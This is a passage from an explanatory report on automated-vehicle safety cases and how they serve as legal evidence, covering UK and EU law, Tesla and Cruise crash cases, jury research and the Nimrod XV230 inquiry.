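In the tests, 1 warning in 1,000 came late. That rate equals the target, so there is still a large chance that the true rate is worse. In 10,000 realistic and independent tests, the team could be 95% confident of meeting the target only if 4 or fewer warnings came late. For 99.99% confidence, it would need more than 9,000 tests with no late warnings.

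The evidence for the two claims comes from different stages of the work. During training, engineers keep adjusting the model in response to the results, so those results can show effort but can't show that the finished model meets the target. To show that, the team needs a final test on data that nobody has used to improve the model. Results from the road are relevant to both claims because they can reveal new ways to reduce the risk and whether the car is encountering conditions that the tests left out.

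The second claim needs a rule for when to stop. The proposal is to record what each round of improvement costs and achieves, and to stop when the gains level off. For the city car, the record might look like this:

| Round of work | Cost | Late warnings per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | 8 |
| More training images | £50,000 | 3 |
| Retraining on difficult cases | £50,000 | 2 |
| Larger model | £200,000 | 1 |
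| More training images again | £200,000 | 1 |

This is much better evidence than a statement that the team did its best, but it does not quite meet the British test. The gains from training have levelled off, but a better camera might still halve late warnings for £100 a car. The team also has to show that it considered other kinds of improvement, and that the cost of those it rejected was grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

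A critic can still attack either claim, by arguing that the target was too lenient or that nobody knows which improvements work best. But stating the claims separately makes it clear which one the critic is attacking. If the safety case concluded only that the software was "sufficiently safe", the company could answer a question about its failure rate by describing how hard it had worked.

### Due diligence in the Automated Vehicles Act

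The due diligence defences in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* apply to offences involving information. A company whose car drives carefully can still commit an offence if it gives the government a wrong figure about the car.

| Section | Who commits the offence, and how | Defence that the accused can prove | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | A company that ignores a formal demand for information, or gives a false answer | All reasonable precautions and all due diligence | 2 years |
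| 24 | A company that gives false safety information or withholds information it had to provide | The same | 5 years |
| 24 | Anyone who destroys or alters safety information to keep it from the government | No due diligence defence | 5 years |
| 25 | Anyone whose section 24 offence concealed a risk that later killed or seriously injured someone | The section 24 offence no longer had a significant effect on the risk | 14 years |
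| 26 | The individual whom the company nominated to answer for the information | That individual's own precautions and diligence | As for section 20 or 24 |
| 27 | A senior manager who consented to the company's offence or connived at it | No due diligence defence | As for section 20 or 24 |

For example, the improved version of the city car drives itself while the person behind the wheel reads a book. The company tells the government that the car detects cyclists as well at dusk as in daylight. An engineer's test report shows that it doesn't, but the team that wrote the application never received the report. The statement is false in a way that would change a reasonable observer's view of the car's safety. The prosecution does not have to prove that anyone at the company meant to deceive.

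The company therefore has to prove its diligence. It might show that it kept a register of every test, that someone checked each statement in the application against the register, and that the engineer had bypassed a system that normally worked. A policy telling staff to be accurate would not help it much. Evidence that it had spent millions on better cameras would not help much either, because the offence is about what it told the government.

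If the car later kills a cyclist at dusk, section 25 may apply. The prosecution must show that accurate information would have revealed a heightened risk of that kind of dangerous incident, so a death from a brake failure would not count. Section 25 has no due diligence defence, but it depends on an offence under section 24, so a company that proves due diligence under section 24 has presumably not committed the more serious offence either. Section 25 has a different defence, which might help a company that had corrected its figures and fixed the cameras before the crash.

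To prove her own diligence, the nominated individual needs access to the test reports and the power to delay an application. The Act requires her consent before the company can nominate her, and she would be wise to get both in writing before she consents.

Senior managers have less to fear because section 27 covers consent and connivance but not neglect, which the equivalent section of the 1974 Act does cover. A manager who reads the dusk report and lets the false statement go out may well be guilty, but one who never asks about the test results probably is not. The section therefore gives managers little incentive to ask.

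### Officers' duties in Australia

Australia's model work safety law, which every state and territory except Victoria has adopted, deals with the manager who doesn't ask. Section 27 of that law requires a company's officers, the people who make or take part in the main decisions about the business, to exercise due diligence to ensure that the company meets its safety duties. They must take reasonable steps to:

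- keep their knowledge of work safety up to date
- understand the company's operations and the hazards that come with them
- ensure that the company has suitable resources and processes for reducing risks, and uses them
- ensure that it receives information about incidents and hazards, considers it and responds in time
- ensure that it has processes for meeting its legal duties, and follows them
- verify that the resources and processes are really in place and in use

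In Australia, due diligence is an officer's duty, not a defence, and the prosecution has to prove that the officer failed in it. A court can convict an officer even if nobody was hurt, and even if it does not convict the company.

To satisfy this duty, an executive of the fleet company would have to do more than approve the money for driver monitors. She would need to find out later whether the depots had fitted them and whether anyone acted on the alarms. She would not have to inspect the cars herself. She could ask for a monthly count of cars with a working monitor and send an auditor to a few depots to check it.

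### Signs of weak diligence

An investigator can often learn more from the dates in a safety file than from its conclusions. Suppose the fleet company decided in March not to hire second supervisors, and did its cost-benefit analysis in June. The analysis may be correct, but it can't have been the reason for the decision. The investigator should check whether the analyst chose the death rate, the value of a life and the disproportion factor to justify the decision. They should also check whether the costs are inflated. For example, the company would overstate the cost of fitting a monitor if it included a day off the road when the car was due for a service that day anyway.

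Many companies keep a list of hazards and mark each one "closed" when they have dealt with it. An entry might say that drivers lose concentration after two hours and that the company closed the risk by updating its training. This entry records what the company did but includes no evidence that it worked. A careful team would leave the entry open until a trial showed that drivers with the new training stayed alert, and would reopen it if alarms from the monitors later suggested otherwise.

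Managers are entitled to overrule engineers, and a file that records no disagreements is itself suspicious. But the company can defend a manager's decision more easily if the manager gave a reason that addressed the engineer's concern. Suppose an engineer writes that nobody has tested the car with cyclists at dusk. If the manager replies "Noted, launch as planned", the file shows that the company knew about the gap and contains no justification for launching anyway. If the manager instead replies that the cars will stay in the depot after 4 p.m. until the tests are finished, the company can explain in court how it responded to the concern, even if the engineer still disagreed.

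## Using the safety case as evidence after an accident

When one of the company's city cars hits a cyclist, the evidence can start to disappear within hours. The car's computer may overwrite its logs, an automatic update may replace the software, and a garage may wipe the memory while repairing the damage. One named person needs the authority to stop this, with a deputy on call at weekends.

| What to preserve | What it can show | How it gets lost |
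|---|---|---|
| Safety case in force that day | What the company claimed and why | Someone corrects it without keeping the original |
| Software and trained model in that car | What the car does when engineers replay the crash | An update replaces them |
| Logs and video | When the software warned and the driver braked | New journeys overwrite them |
| Training and test data | Whether anyone had tested the car with cyclists at dusk | A supplier deletes them when its contract ends |
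| Hazard log | Which dangers the company knew about | Staff tidy up old entries |
| Sign-offs and objections | Who accepted the risk, and who disagreed | People leave and IT closes their email accounts |
| Earlier incident reports | Whether the same thing had happened before | Each depot keeps its own |

The cyclist and the supervising driver also need to act quickly, because the logs may be the only proof that the warning came late. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025), the lawyer Mike Nelson advises Tesla owners to ask their insurer to hold a wrecked car until they know what happened. The cyclist's solicitor can ask the company in writing to keep its records. If the company then deletes them, a court may infer that the records would have harmed its case.

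### The crash data in Benavides v. Tesla

In April 2019 a Tesla Model S drove through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph. Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, was on, and the driver was looking for a phone he had dropped. The car hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Angulo and Benavides Leon's family sued Tesla, mainly claiming that the car was defective.

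The key evidence was a "collision snapshot", a package of data about what the car had detected before the crash. Thadani and Siddiqui's *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* describes how the snapshot went missing. The car uploaded it to Tesla moments after the crash, then automatically marked its own copy for deletion. About two months later, a police investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician gave him other data and told him it was corrupted. The plaintiffs' lawyers began asking for the crash data in 2023. Tesla searched its servers, found no snapshot and said the car had never sent a complete one.

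In 2024 the lawyers obtained the computers from the police. Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot unit to see what it held, but a hacker advising the plaintiffs objected that this could destroy the evidence. He worked from a copy of the memory instead. Within minutes he found the key data and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot on the night of the crash.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) denied the plaintiffs' request for a ruling against Tesla without a trial. Judge Beth Bloom found that Tesla had negligently failed to locate data it had held all along, but she was not persuaded that it had deliberately hidden the data or tried to destroy it. The plaintiffs also had everything they needed three months before the trial. She ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' costs of searching for the data.

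Another Florida judge, Michael Robinson, was harsher in a separate fatal crash case. In October 2025 he found that Tesla had "acted willfully or with contumacious and deliberate disregard" for two court orders, Electrek reported. According to *Tesla Sanctioned For Withholding Docs In Fatal Crash Case* (Bolado, 2025), Tesla had repeatedly failed to produce documents about vehicle testing, then supplied them in a format that made them almost useless. A company should therefore check, before any accident, that it can export its safety records in a form outsiders can search.

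Once both sides in *Benavides* had the snapshot, they disagreed about what it proved. The car had detected a vehicle from about 170 feet away and a pedestrian from about 116 feet. The plaintiffs' lawyer said the car had failed to warn the driver that the road was ending. Tesla's lawyer said the driver would have had plenty of time to react if he had been paying attention. At 62 mph, the car covers 170 feet in less than 2 seconds, and no driver could stop in that distance. Tesla's argument therefore depended on what an attentive driver would have noticed before the car did, such as the stop sign and the flashing red light.

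In August 2025 the jury assigned 33% of the fault to Tesla and the rest to the driver. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and awarded another $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. The division of fault determined less than a fifth of the $243 million awarded against Tesla. When Tesla asked for a new trial, it called the dispute over the data irrelevant, but a person familiar with the company's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute had probably affected the verdict significantly. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Tesla also said it would pay far less than the full amount because of a pre-trial agreement.

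Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026), and Tesla appealed. In a brief, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to overturn the judgment or limit the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August.

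### Who can obtain the record

Suppose the car that hit the cyclist was the improved version, which the British government has authorised to drive itself. Four kinds of people may want its safety case, and each can use it differently.

| Reader | What they want to know | How they get the safety case | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety inspector | What caused the crash | By demanding it from anyone who has it, or by searching premises | May not express an opinion on blame |
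| Regulator | Whether the car is still safe and legal | By sending the company a notice | May use it only for purposes listed in the Act |
| Prosecutor | Whether someone committed a crime | Through police searches and court orders | Often cannot use a compelled statement against the person who made it |
| Injured claimant | Who has to pay | Through disclosure in a lawsuit | Cannot see legally privileged documents |

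The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the government to appoint civil servants as inspectors. They can order people not to touch evidence. They can enter and search premises, normally with a warrant, and may interview a suspect before the police do. But the Act restricts what can be done with the information they collect. An inspector who passes it on without authority can go to prison for up to two years, so the cyclist's lawyer can't get the interview notes just by asking for them.

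The inspectors investigate incidents that involve authorised automated vehicles or arise from their presence on the road, so they would not normally investigate a crash involving the original city car and its supervising driver. The police would investigate whether somebody had committed an offence, and the driver would be the obvious suspect.

The Secretary of State for Transport, as regulator, can demand documents from the self-driving entity or the licensed operator, and can require either company to make an employee or contractor available for questioning, even one who lives abroad. The regulator has no such power over the camera's supplier, although an inspector could demand the supplier's part of the safety case. A manufacturer that relies on a supplier's safety argument should make sure that its contract entitles it to a full copy.

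Section 22 of the Act limits the use of compelled statements. Suppose the head of perception tells the regulator, in a compulsory interview, "I knew that nobody had tested the car at dusk." If prosecutors later charge her with manslaughter, they cannot use that answer against her unless she brings it up herself. They can use the answer if they charge her under the Act with withholding information or giving false information.

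The protection is also limited to criminal proceedings against the person who made the statement, so her answer might help to convict her manager. It does not seem to cover documents that existed before the regulator asked for them. If she had written the same sentence in the hazard log in February, prosecutors could use it against her.

Claimants usually have to sue, or show that they are likely to, before they can see a company's internal documents. In an English lawsuit, each side normally has to disclose relevant documents even if they damage its own case. The main exception is legal privilege, which the House of Lords considered in *Waugh v British Railways Board* (1979). A railway worker had died in a collision, and his widow wanted the Board's internal report on it. The Board had to hand it over because preparing for a lawsuit was not its dominant reason for writing the report. A safety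 case written to get a car approved would not be privileged either, but a study that the company's lawyers commission after a crash probably would be.

### Cruise's incomplete reports

A company can preserve all its data and still mislead the regulator by leaving something out of its account. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car ran her over and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

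Cruise employees met officials the next day and tried to show them a video of the whole incident. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that internet problems had probably prevented some officials from seeing it clearly. The employees knew about the dragging but did not mention it, because they had planned to rely on the video to show it. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later.

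Cruise's written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration also left out the dragging. The company agreed to pay the agency a $1.5 million penalty in September 2024. In November, Cruise admitted filing a false report and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine under a deal that deferred prosecution. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis the following month.

The car's second movement mattered more for future safety than the first collision, which another driver had started. The car's software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so it moved the car when the car should have stayed still. A regulator who heard only about the first collision would have had no reason to ask about the second movement. In Britain, leaving such a fact out of a required report could be an offence under the Automated Vehicles Act. The person who signs an incident report should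 therefore watch the full video and check the text against it before sending the report.

### Investigators' reports in court

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates major American transport accidents and determines their probable cause. A federal statute bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages arising from the accident. The Board's rules apply this ban to reports containing the Board's conclusions, but allow courts to admit factual reports by its investigators. An injured cyclist could use an investigator's measurements of the skid marks, but would have to hire her own expert to explain the cause.

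English courts are more willing to admit investigators' conclusions. In *Rogers v Hoyle* (2014), the family of a man who died in a biplane crash sued the pilot and relied on a report by the Air Accidents Investigation Branch. The pilot argued that the court should exclude the report, which included the investigators' opinions. The Court of Appeal admitted it as useful evidence because expert investigators had gathered and explained the facts. The trial judge could decide how much weight to give each part.

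The American rule keeps investigators from becoming witnesses for one side, and may encourage people to speak to them openly. But it also makes each party pay for expert work that a public body has already done, which is harder for an injured person than for a manufacturer. The English approach spares claimants some of that expense, though an engineer who expects her words to be used in court may say less about what went wrong.

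Britain has not settled whether courts may admit inspectors' reports on automated vehicles. The Automated Vehicles Act leaves the government to make regulations on this. The Act lets a report include findings from which readers could infer blame, such as that the operator had not cleaned the lens for nine days. Without regulations, a claimant's lawyer would probably cite *Rogers v Hoyle* to argue that a report is admissible.

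### Compensation claims in Britain

A cyclist hit by an authorised car may never need to read its safety case. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the vehicle's insurer has to compensate people injured in an accident that the vehicle caused while driving itself, and they do not have to prove that anyone was careless.

The safety case becomes relevant if the insurer refuses to pay. *AI evidence and the future of motor vehicle accident disputes* (Pattinson, Tekkesinoglu and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical car that drives itself into a bollard near roadworks on a rainy day. The manufacturer did not design the car to drive itself through roadworks. The insurer could say that the car was not driving itself, or that the person in the driving seat was at fault. A court would want to know what the manufacturer had claimed about roadworks, and how the car was supposed to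 hand over control when it reached them.

The Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes strict liability for defective products, but Pattinson and colleagues think that AI falls outside its definition of a product, so someone injured by defective AI would have to sue for negligence. Their conclusion seems too strong for AI built into a car, since the car is a product and its software could make it unsafe. It is more plausible for software that a hospital downloads. The Law Commission began reviewing this area of law in 2025.

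In a negligence claim, the court looks at how the manufacturer worked as well as what it produced. Pattinson and colleagues illustrate this with *Donoghue v Stevenson*, the 1932 case about a woman who said she had found a snail in her ginger beer. If the manufacturer had kept a spotless factory and taken proper precautions against snails, they argue, her claim would have failed even though the snail made her ill. A safety case can serve as evidence of this kind of care, provided that people worked as it describes.

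### The new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes a manufacturer's records much more important. It confirms that software, including AI, is a product. Liability is strict, but an injured person still has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it.

An outsider can find it almost impossible to prove these things about a complex AI system. The directive therefore allows a court to order disclosure. Suppose the company sells its city car in France, and a cyclist in Lyon has two witnesses who say the car never slowed down. If their testimony makes her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court has to protect trade secrets. The court can also require the company to present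 the evidence in an accessible and understandable way, so handing over unlabelled sensor data might not be enough.

The court must presume that the car was **defective** if any of these is true:

- the company fails to disclose the evidence as ordered
- the car broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm
- an obvious malfunction caused the harm during reasonably foreseeable use

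If the car was defective and the injury is typical of that defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the injury. If the cyclist still faces excessive difficulty in proving her case, particularly because of its technical complexity, she only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court then presumes it.

The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence. For example, it might use its logs to show that the brakes worked and that the cyclist rode out from behind a lorry, one metre in front of the vehicle. Evidence that its engineers worked hard would not rebut any of them.

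A manufacturer may also escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the relevant time was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. A dated safety case could help, but the manufacturer would have to show that nobody could have discovered the defect, not just that its own staff did not know about it. Member states can restrict this defence. A manufacturer generally cannot escape liability by arguing that the defect arose after the sale if it came from software, or a lack of security updates, that was still under the manufacturer's control.

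The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive continues to apply to older ones. Two identical cars in the same fleet could therefore come under different rules, so the company needs a record of when each was first sold or put into use. A substantial software change may make an older car count as a new product.

Member states must write the directive into national law by the same date. A lawyer needs to check each country's legislation, because the cyclist generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. If France missed the deadline, its courts would have to interpret existing French law in line with the directive as far as they could.

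The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault, but withdrew it in 2025. The directive would have allowed courts to order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, to presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. Without it, negligence claims involving AI still depend mainly on national law, while the strict product liability rules are largely the same across the EU.

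### How the same record helps and hurts

Suppose the supervised city car's safety case reaches court after the crash. Each side's lawyers can use the same entries:

| Entry | The company's lawyer | The cyclist's lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| "One warning in 1,000 will come late. Accepted by the chief executive on 20 February." | The company measured the risk and made a considered decision | The company knew that this would happen |
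| "The depot manager checks every driver every 10 minutes." | The company provided supervision | On 10 March he had not checked this driver for 40 minutes |
| "The lens must be clean." | The company had identified the hazard | Nobody had the task of cleaning it |
| "No tests at dusk yet. Cars return to the depot by 4 p.m." | The company restricted the car until it had more evidence | The crash happened at 4:20 p.m. |

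The entry about late warnings does the company less harm than it seems to. A claimant in negligence has to show that the harm was foreseeable, and the entry makes this easy. But deleting it would not have made the risk unforeseeable, because the court asks what a *reasonable* company would have foreseen. Without the entry, the company would have to explain why it overlooked an obvious danger, and would have no evidence that it had done anything about it.

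The broken promises in the safety case are more damaging. The law may not require a check every 10 minutes, and a company is not automatically negligent because it broke its own rule. But this company had decided that the checks were necessary, so it can hardly argue that a sensible company would have done without them. A team trying to impress a regulator should therefore avoid promising more than it can deliver.

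*Benavides* shows why the reasons for leaving out a safety feature also matter. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, monitored drivers with a camera, and made the car brake for obstacles outside its lane. Business groups supporting Tesla reply in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that none of these features was customary in 2019, and that the extra braking might have made cars stop for hazards that weren't there and cause other collisions.

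Florida law judges a design by the state of the art at the time of manufacture. An analysis dated 2019, comparing crashes prevented with crashes caused by false braking, would therefore be much more persuasive than an argument written by lawyers in 2026. But it would support only the decision about braking, and the manufacturer would need a different reason for not monitoring the driver, since a camera pointing into the car does not cause false braking.

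Improvements made after the crash can also mislead a court. If the company releases version 8 with better detection of cyclists at dusk, a jury may think it has admitted that version 7 was unsafe. American federal courts do not allow claimants to use a later safety measure as proof of negligence or a defect. Claimants may use it for other purposes, such as showing that the improvement was possible if the company denies that it was. Without this rule, a company might put off fixing its cars until the lawsuit was over.

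### How jurors react to a risk analysis

In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages after a fire severely burned the passengers of a Chevrolet Malibu. The trial judge later cut the award to about $1.1 billion. Viscusi's *Corporate risk analysis* explains that the award arose partly because the company had compared the cost of design changes with the risk of burn injuries.

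The economist W. Kip Viscusi tested whether jurors generally punish companies for doing such analyses. He gave almost 500 jury-eligible people a description of a car accident, varying whether and how the company had analysed the risk beforehand. *Corporate Risk Analysis* reports that even a sound cost-benefit analysis did not make punitive damages less likely. According to a summary of the discussion paper, Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, such analyses even made punitive awards more frequent.

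The awards were also larger when the company had placed a higher value on a life. This is perverse, because a higher value justifies spending more on safety. Viscusi thinks the figure acted as an anchor, a starting point for people's own estimates. If the fleet company values a life at £2.5 million instead of £1 million, it has to buy more safety measures, but a jury may also award more against it.

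The psychologist Robert MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, was not surprised by the result. He pointed to the public anger at Ford, which had decided after a cost-benefit analysis not to make an $11 safety change to each Pinto. People may object to a company deciding by itself that a stranger's life is not worth $11, even if its calculations are sound.

The participants in these experiments considered hypothetical cases on their own, whereas real jurors hear days of evidence and discuss it together. In another experiment, reported in *Punitive Damages* (Viscusi, 2002), the size of awards varied with how the company's analysis was presented. Judges seem less likely to make these mistakes. In Viscusi's *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, a sample of state judges held fewer mistaken beliefs about risk than the jurors and were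 less inclined to demand zero risk.

The problem is therefore smaller in England, where judges decide almost all injury claims without a jury and rarely award punitive damages. An American company has an incentive not to write its analysis down, but it would then have little evidence that it had considered the risk at all, and its engineers would have to decide with less information. A better approach is to record the whole decision, including the alternatives, their side effects and what the company did to reduce the remaining risk, so that a jury has more to consider than the price put on a life.

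### What a log can prove

On 19 June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house at more than 70 mph, killing a 76-year-old woman. The driver told police that the car had been driving itself and he had passed out (The Next Web, *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*). Within days Tesla's head of AI wrote on X that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

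*Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot* (Stan, 2026) describes how the woman's family sued both Tesla and the driver before any investigator had reported. Prosecutors charged the driver with manslaughter on 1 July, according to Covering Katy. Two weeks later, the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) supported Tesla's account. Data from the car indicated that the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's driver-assistance system, and then overridden it by pressing the accelerator to 100%.

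Fortune (2026) said the pedal data suggested that the software was not to blame. The data do undermine the claim that the software commanded the acceleration, but the NTSB's report is preliminary and does not determine the cause of the crash. A pedal reading cannot show whether a driver pressed the accelerator deliberately, mistook it for the brake or lost consciousness with a foot on it. It also cannot settle whether a car should be designed to allow full acceleration on a street with a 30 mph limit. The Chamber of Commerce says that the driver in *Benavides* was also overriding the system by pressing the accelerator, and the jury still assigned a third of the fault to Tesla.

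A log may also be too coarse to settle a dispute. In the invented crash, the warning and the braking were each half a second late. If the car records the brake pedal only once a second, its log cannot show whether the driver took 1.5 seconds to respond or 2. If the warning and the brakes use separate clocks that differ by half a second, the log could lead investigators to blame the wrong one. The manufacturer should decide before release which disputes the log might have to settle, and test whether it is accurate enough to settle them.

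Sometimes the person who needs the log does not control it. Under the Automated Vehicles Act, a user-in-charge who claims immunity for how the car drove has to prove that the self-driving feature was engaged. The evidence is likely to be on the servers of the company, which might prefer the log to show that a human was driving. The Act lets the government require companies to collect data and share it, including with insurers. The regulations should ensure that an accused user can get it too.

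English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. Until 2000, prosecutors who relied on computer records had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the records. Parliament removed that requirement because it was burdensome, and the courts returned to the presumption.

Between 1999 and 2015, in the Post Office scandal, courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in local post offices, many of them on evidence from Horizon, an accounting system that could show false shortfalls. The accused could not easily produce evidence of bugs because the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, held the records. An accused driver could be in the same position. If the safety case included known faults and a court ordered its disclosure, the driver's expert could start from those faults.

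It is unclear what "working properly" means for machine learning. A detector that misses 1 cyclist in 1,000 may be performing as its makers expected when it misses one. If the log contains the entry "no obstacle", the presumption may help to prove that the detector produced that output, but a court would need video or a witness to establish that the road was empty.

In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption in criminal cases that computers work correctly. Any reform has to distinguish between kinds of computer evidence, because requiring an expert to vouch for every breathalyser and speed camera would overload the courts. The software in a self-driving car is much more complicated than either device, so there is a good case for requiring a prosecutor who relies on it to disclose its known faults and show that it was reliable on the point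 at issue.

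## Two accidents compared with their safety records: Nimrod and Tempe

Two real accidents are better evidence than the invented city car of how investigators might use a safety record. An RAF Nimrod that exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, had a completed safety case, which people in three organisations had written or approved. The aircraft had no AI on board, but its safety case became the main evidence in an inquiry into who was responsible for the deaths. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the company had detailed data about what the car did but no formal safety plan.

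### The loss of Nimrod XV230

XV230 was a reconnaissance aircraft that entered RAF service in 1969. On 2 September 2006, over Helmand province, it caught fire after refuelling in mid-air. The fire started in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. The aircraft exploded, and everyone on board died.

Enemy forces near the crash site cut the investigation short, and most of the wreckage later disappeared. Using photographs and recordings, an RAF Board of Inquiry concluded that escaped fuel had probably caught fire on a hot-air duct that could reach 400 degrees.

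This danger had built up over 20 years. Hawker Siddeley fitted the original duct in about 1969. British Aerospace added more hot ducting in about 1979 and permanent equipment for mid-air refuelling in about 1989. BAE Systems, the successor to both companies, was therefore checking its predecessors' designs when it worked on the aircraft's safety case.

The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, an aviation barrister, to investigate further. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* reproduces his instructions, which included assessing "where responsibility lies for any failures". He published his findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

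### How three organisations handled one hazard

The safety case took from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The review's executive summary, which appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes who did the work and how badly it went:

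| Organisation | Its task | What Haddon-Cave found |
|---|---|---|
| BAE Systems | Carry out the first two phases of the work | Left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and deliberately did not tell its customer how many |
| Ministry of Defence (MOD) Nimrod team | Manage the project and complete the third phase | Gave the project to a relatively junior person, did not read BAE's reports carefully and signed off the work |
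| QinetiQ, a defence technology company | Give independent advice | Signed off BAE's work without reading any of its reports |

The safety case listed the fire risk from the hot duct as Hazard H73, although Haddon-Cave wrote that the case "missed the key dangers". BAE had not assessed the risk properly and left it open and unclassified. The MOD team then classified it as "Tolerable". Army Technology reported that the team's leader, George Baber, told the inquest that the assessment had graded an explosion in that part of the aircraft as "improbable".

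In November 2004, before the team had finished its work, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have served as a warning.

BAE's reports did show which hazards were open, so a careful reader at the MOD or QinetiQ could have discovered the problem. But at handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave both organisations the impression that it had finished the job. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), a later speech, describes the sign-off as taking place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. The engineers and crews at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, had no part in the safety case, and very few of them knew it existed.

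Haddon-Cave attributed much of this to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. A long record is some evidence of safety, but the Nimrod had built up much of its record before the MOD added permanent refuelling equipment. The aircraft was also getting older, and the RAF had been using it more heavily since the late 1990s. The people working on the safety case therefore needed to ask whether the old record still applied, but they treated the work as a box-ticking exercise.

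### The ten people Haddon-Cave named

Haddon-Cave criticised ten individuals by name. Three worked for BAE: its chief airworthiness engineer, the leader of the safety case task, and the manager for flight systems and avionics. Three were in the MOD's Nimrod team: the head of air vehicle, the safety manager and Baber. Two were QinetiQ managers. The other two had successively run the Defence Logistics Organisation, the part of the MOD that supported equipment in service.

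According to SKYbrary's *Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave judged people by the standards that could reasonably have been expected of them at the time, given their rank, role and responsibilities. He said he named them only where this was "necessary, fair, proportionate and in the public interest". In the York group's terms, he compared people's conduct with their role responsibilities.

The safety case could have led him to eight of the ten, because they had jobs connected with it. He criticised the other two, both logistics chiefs, for presiding over cuts and reorganisations that distracted people from safety. *The Nimrod Review* describes an organisation under huge pressure to cut its output costs by 20% in five years. An investigator who read only the safety case would have had no reason to look for the people who set the budget.

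Haddon-Cave traced the cuts to a defence review in 1998. A critical website, *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, argues that the MOD had been running down its airworthiness system under a policy from January 1988, and that Haddon-Cave disregarded the evidence for this. If that is right, some of the people most responsible for the state of the system had left long before anyone started the safety case.

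### BAE's dispute over the cause

BAE responded to the review by saying that "the cause of the accident will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash [includes company responses]*. In the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*, the company also accepted full responsibility for failings in its safety work between 2001 and 2004 and apologised unreservedly. The two positions are consistent, because a company can admit that it did its job badly and still deny that this caused an accident.

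BAE had a point about the fuel. Haddon-Cave thought it had most likely overflowed during refuelling, but he considered two other sources possible, and the coroner reached a different conclusion. The source affects whether the refuelling equipment was to blame, but it matters much less for Hazard H73, because all three possibilities put fuel near the same hot duct, and Haddon-Cave had no doubt that the duct ignited it.

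He also concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident. This assumes that the MOD would have acted on a correct assessment while under pressure to save money. It probably would have for a catastrophic fire risk, but nobody can test this.

### What happened in law

The men's widows won £15 million in compensation from the MOD, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *An RAF officer faces court martial over Nimrod deaths* (2011). Defense Industry Daily's *Coroner Delivers Scathing Indictment of UK Nimrod Fleet, Procedures* reported that some families also considered seeking corporate manslaughter charges against BAE and QinetiQ. The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 would not have helped them, because it came into force in 2008 and does not cover earlier failings. Under the older law, prosecutors had to prove the personal guilt of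 a senior individual who could be identified with the company, which is hard when many people each did part of the work badly.

RAF police began investigating Baber and another officer in December 2009. In March 2011 the Bureau reported that the police had found enough evidence to charge Baber, who faced up to two years in prison. But the case never reached a court martial. *Silence thwarts justice for Nimrod victims* (Owen, 2012) reported that Baber had faced no disciplinary action, although the review had given him the "lion's share of the blame" for neglecting the safety case. One victim's family had heard there was no realistic prospect of conviction.

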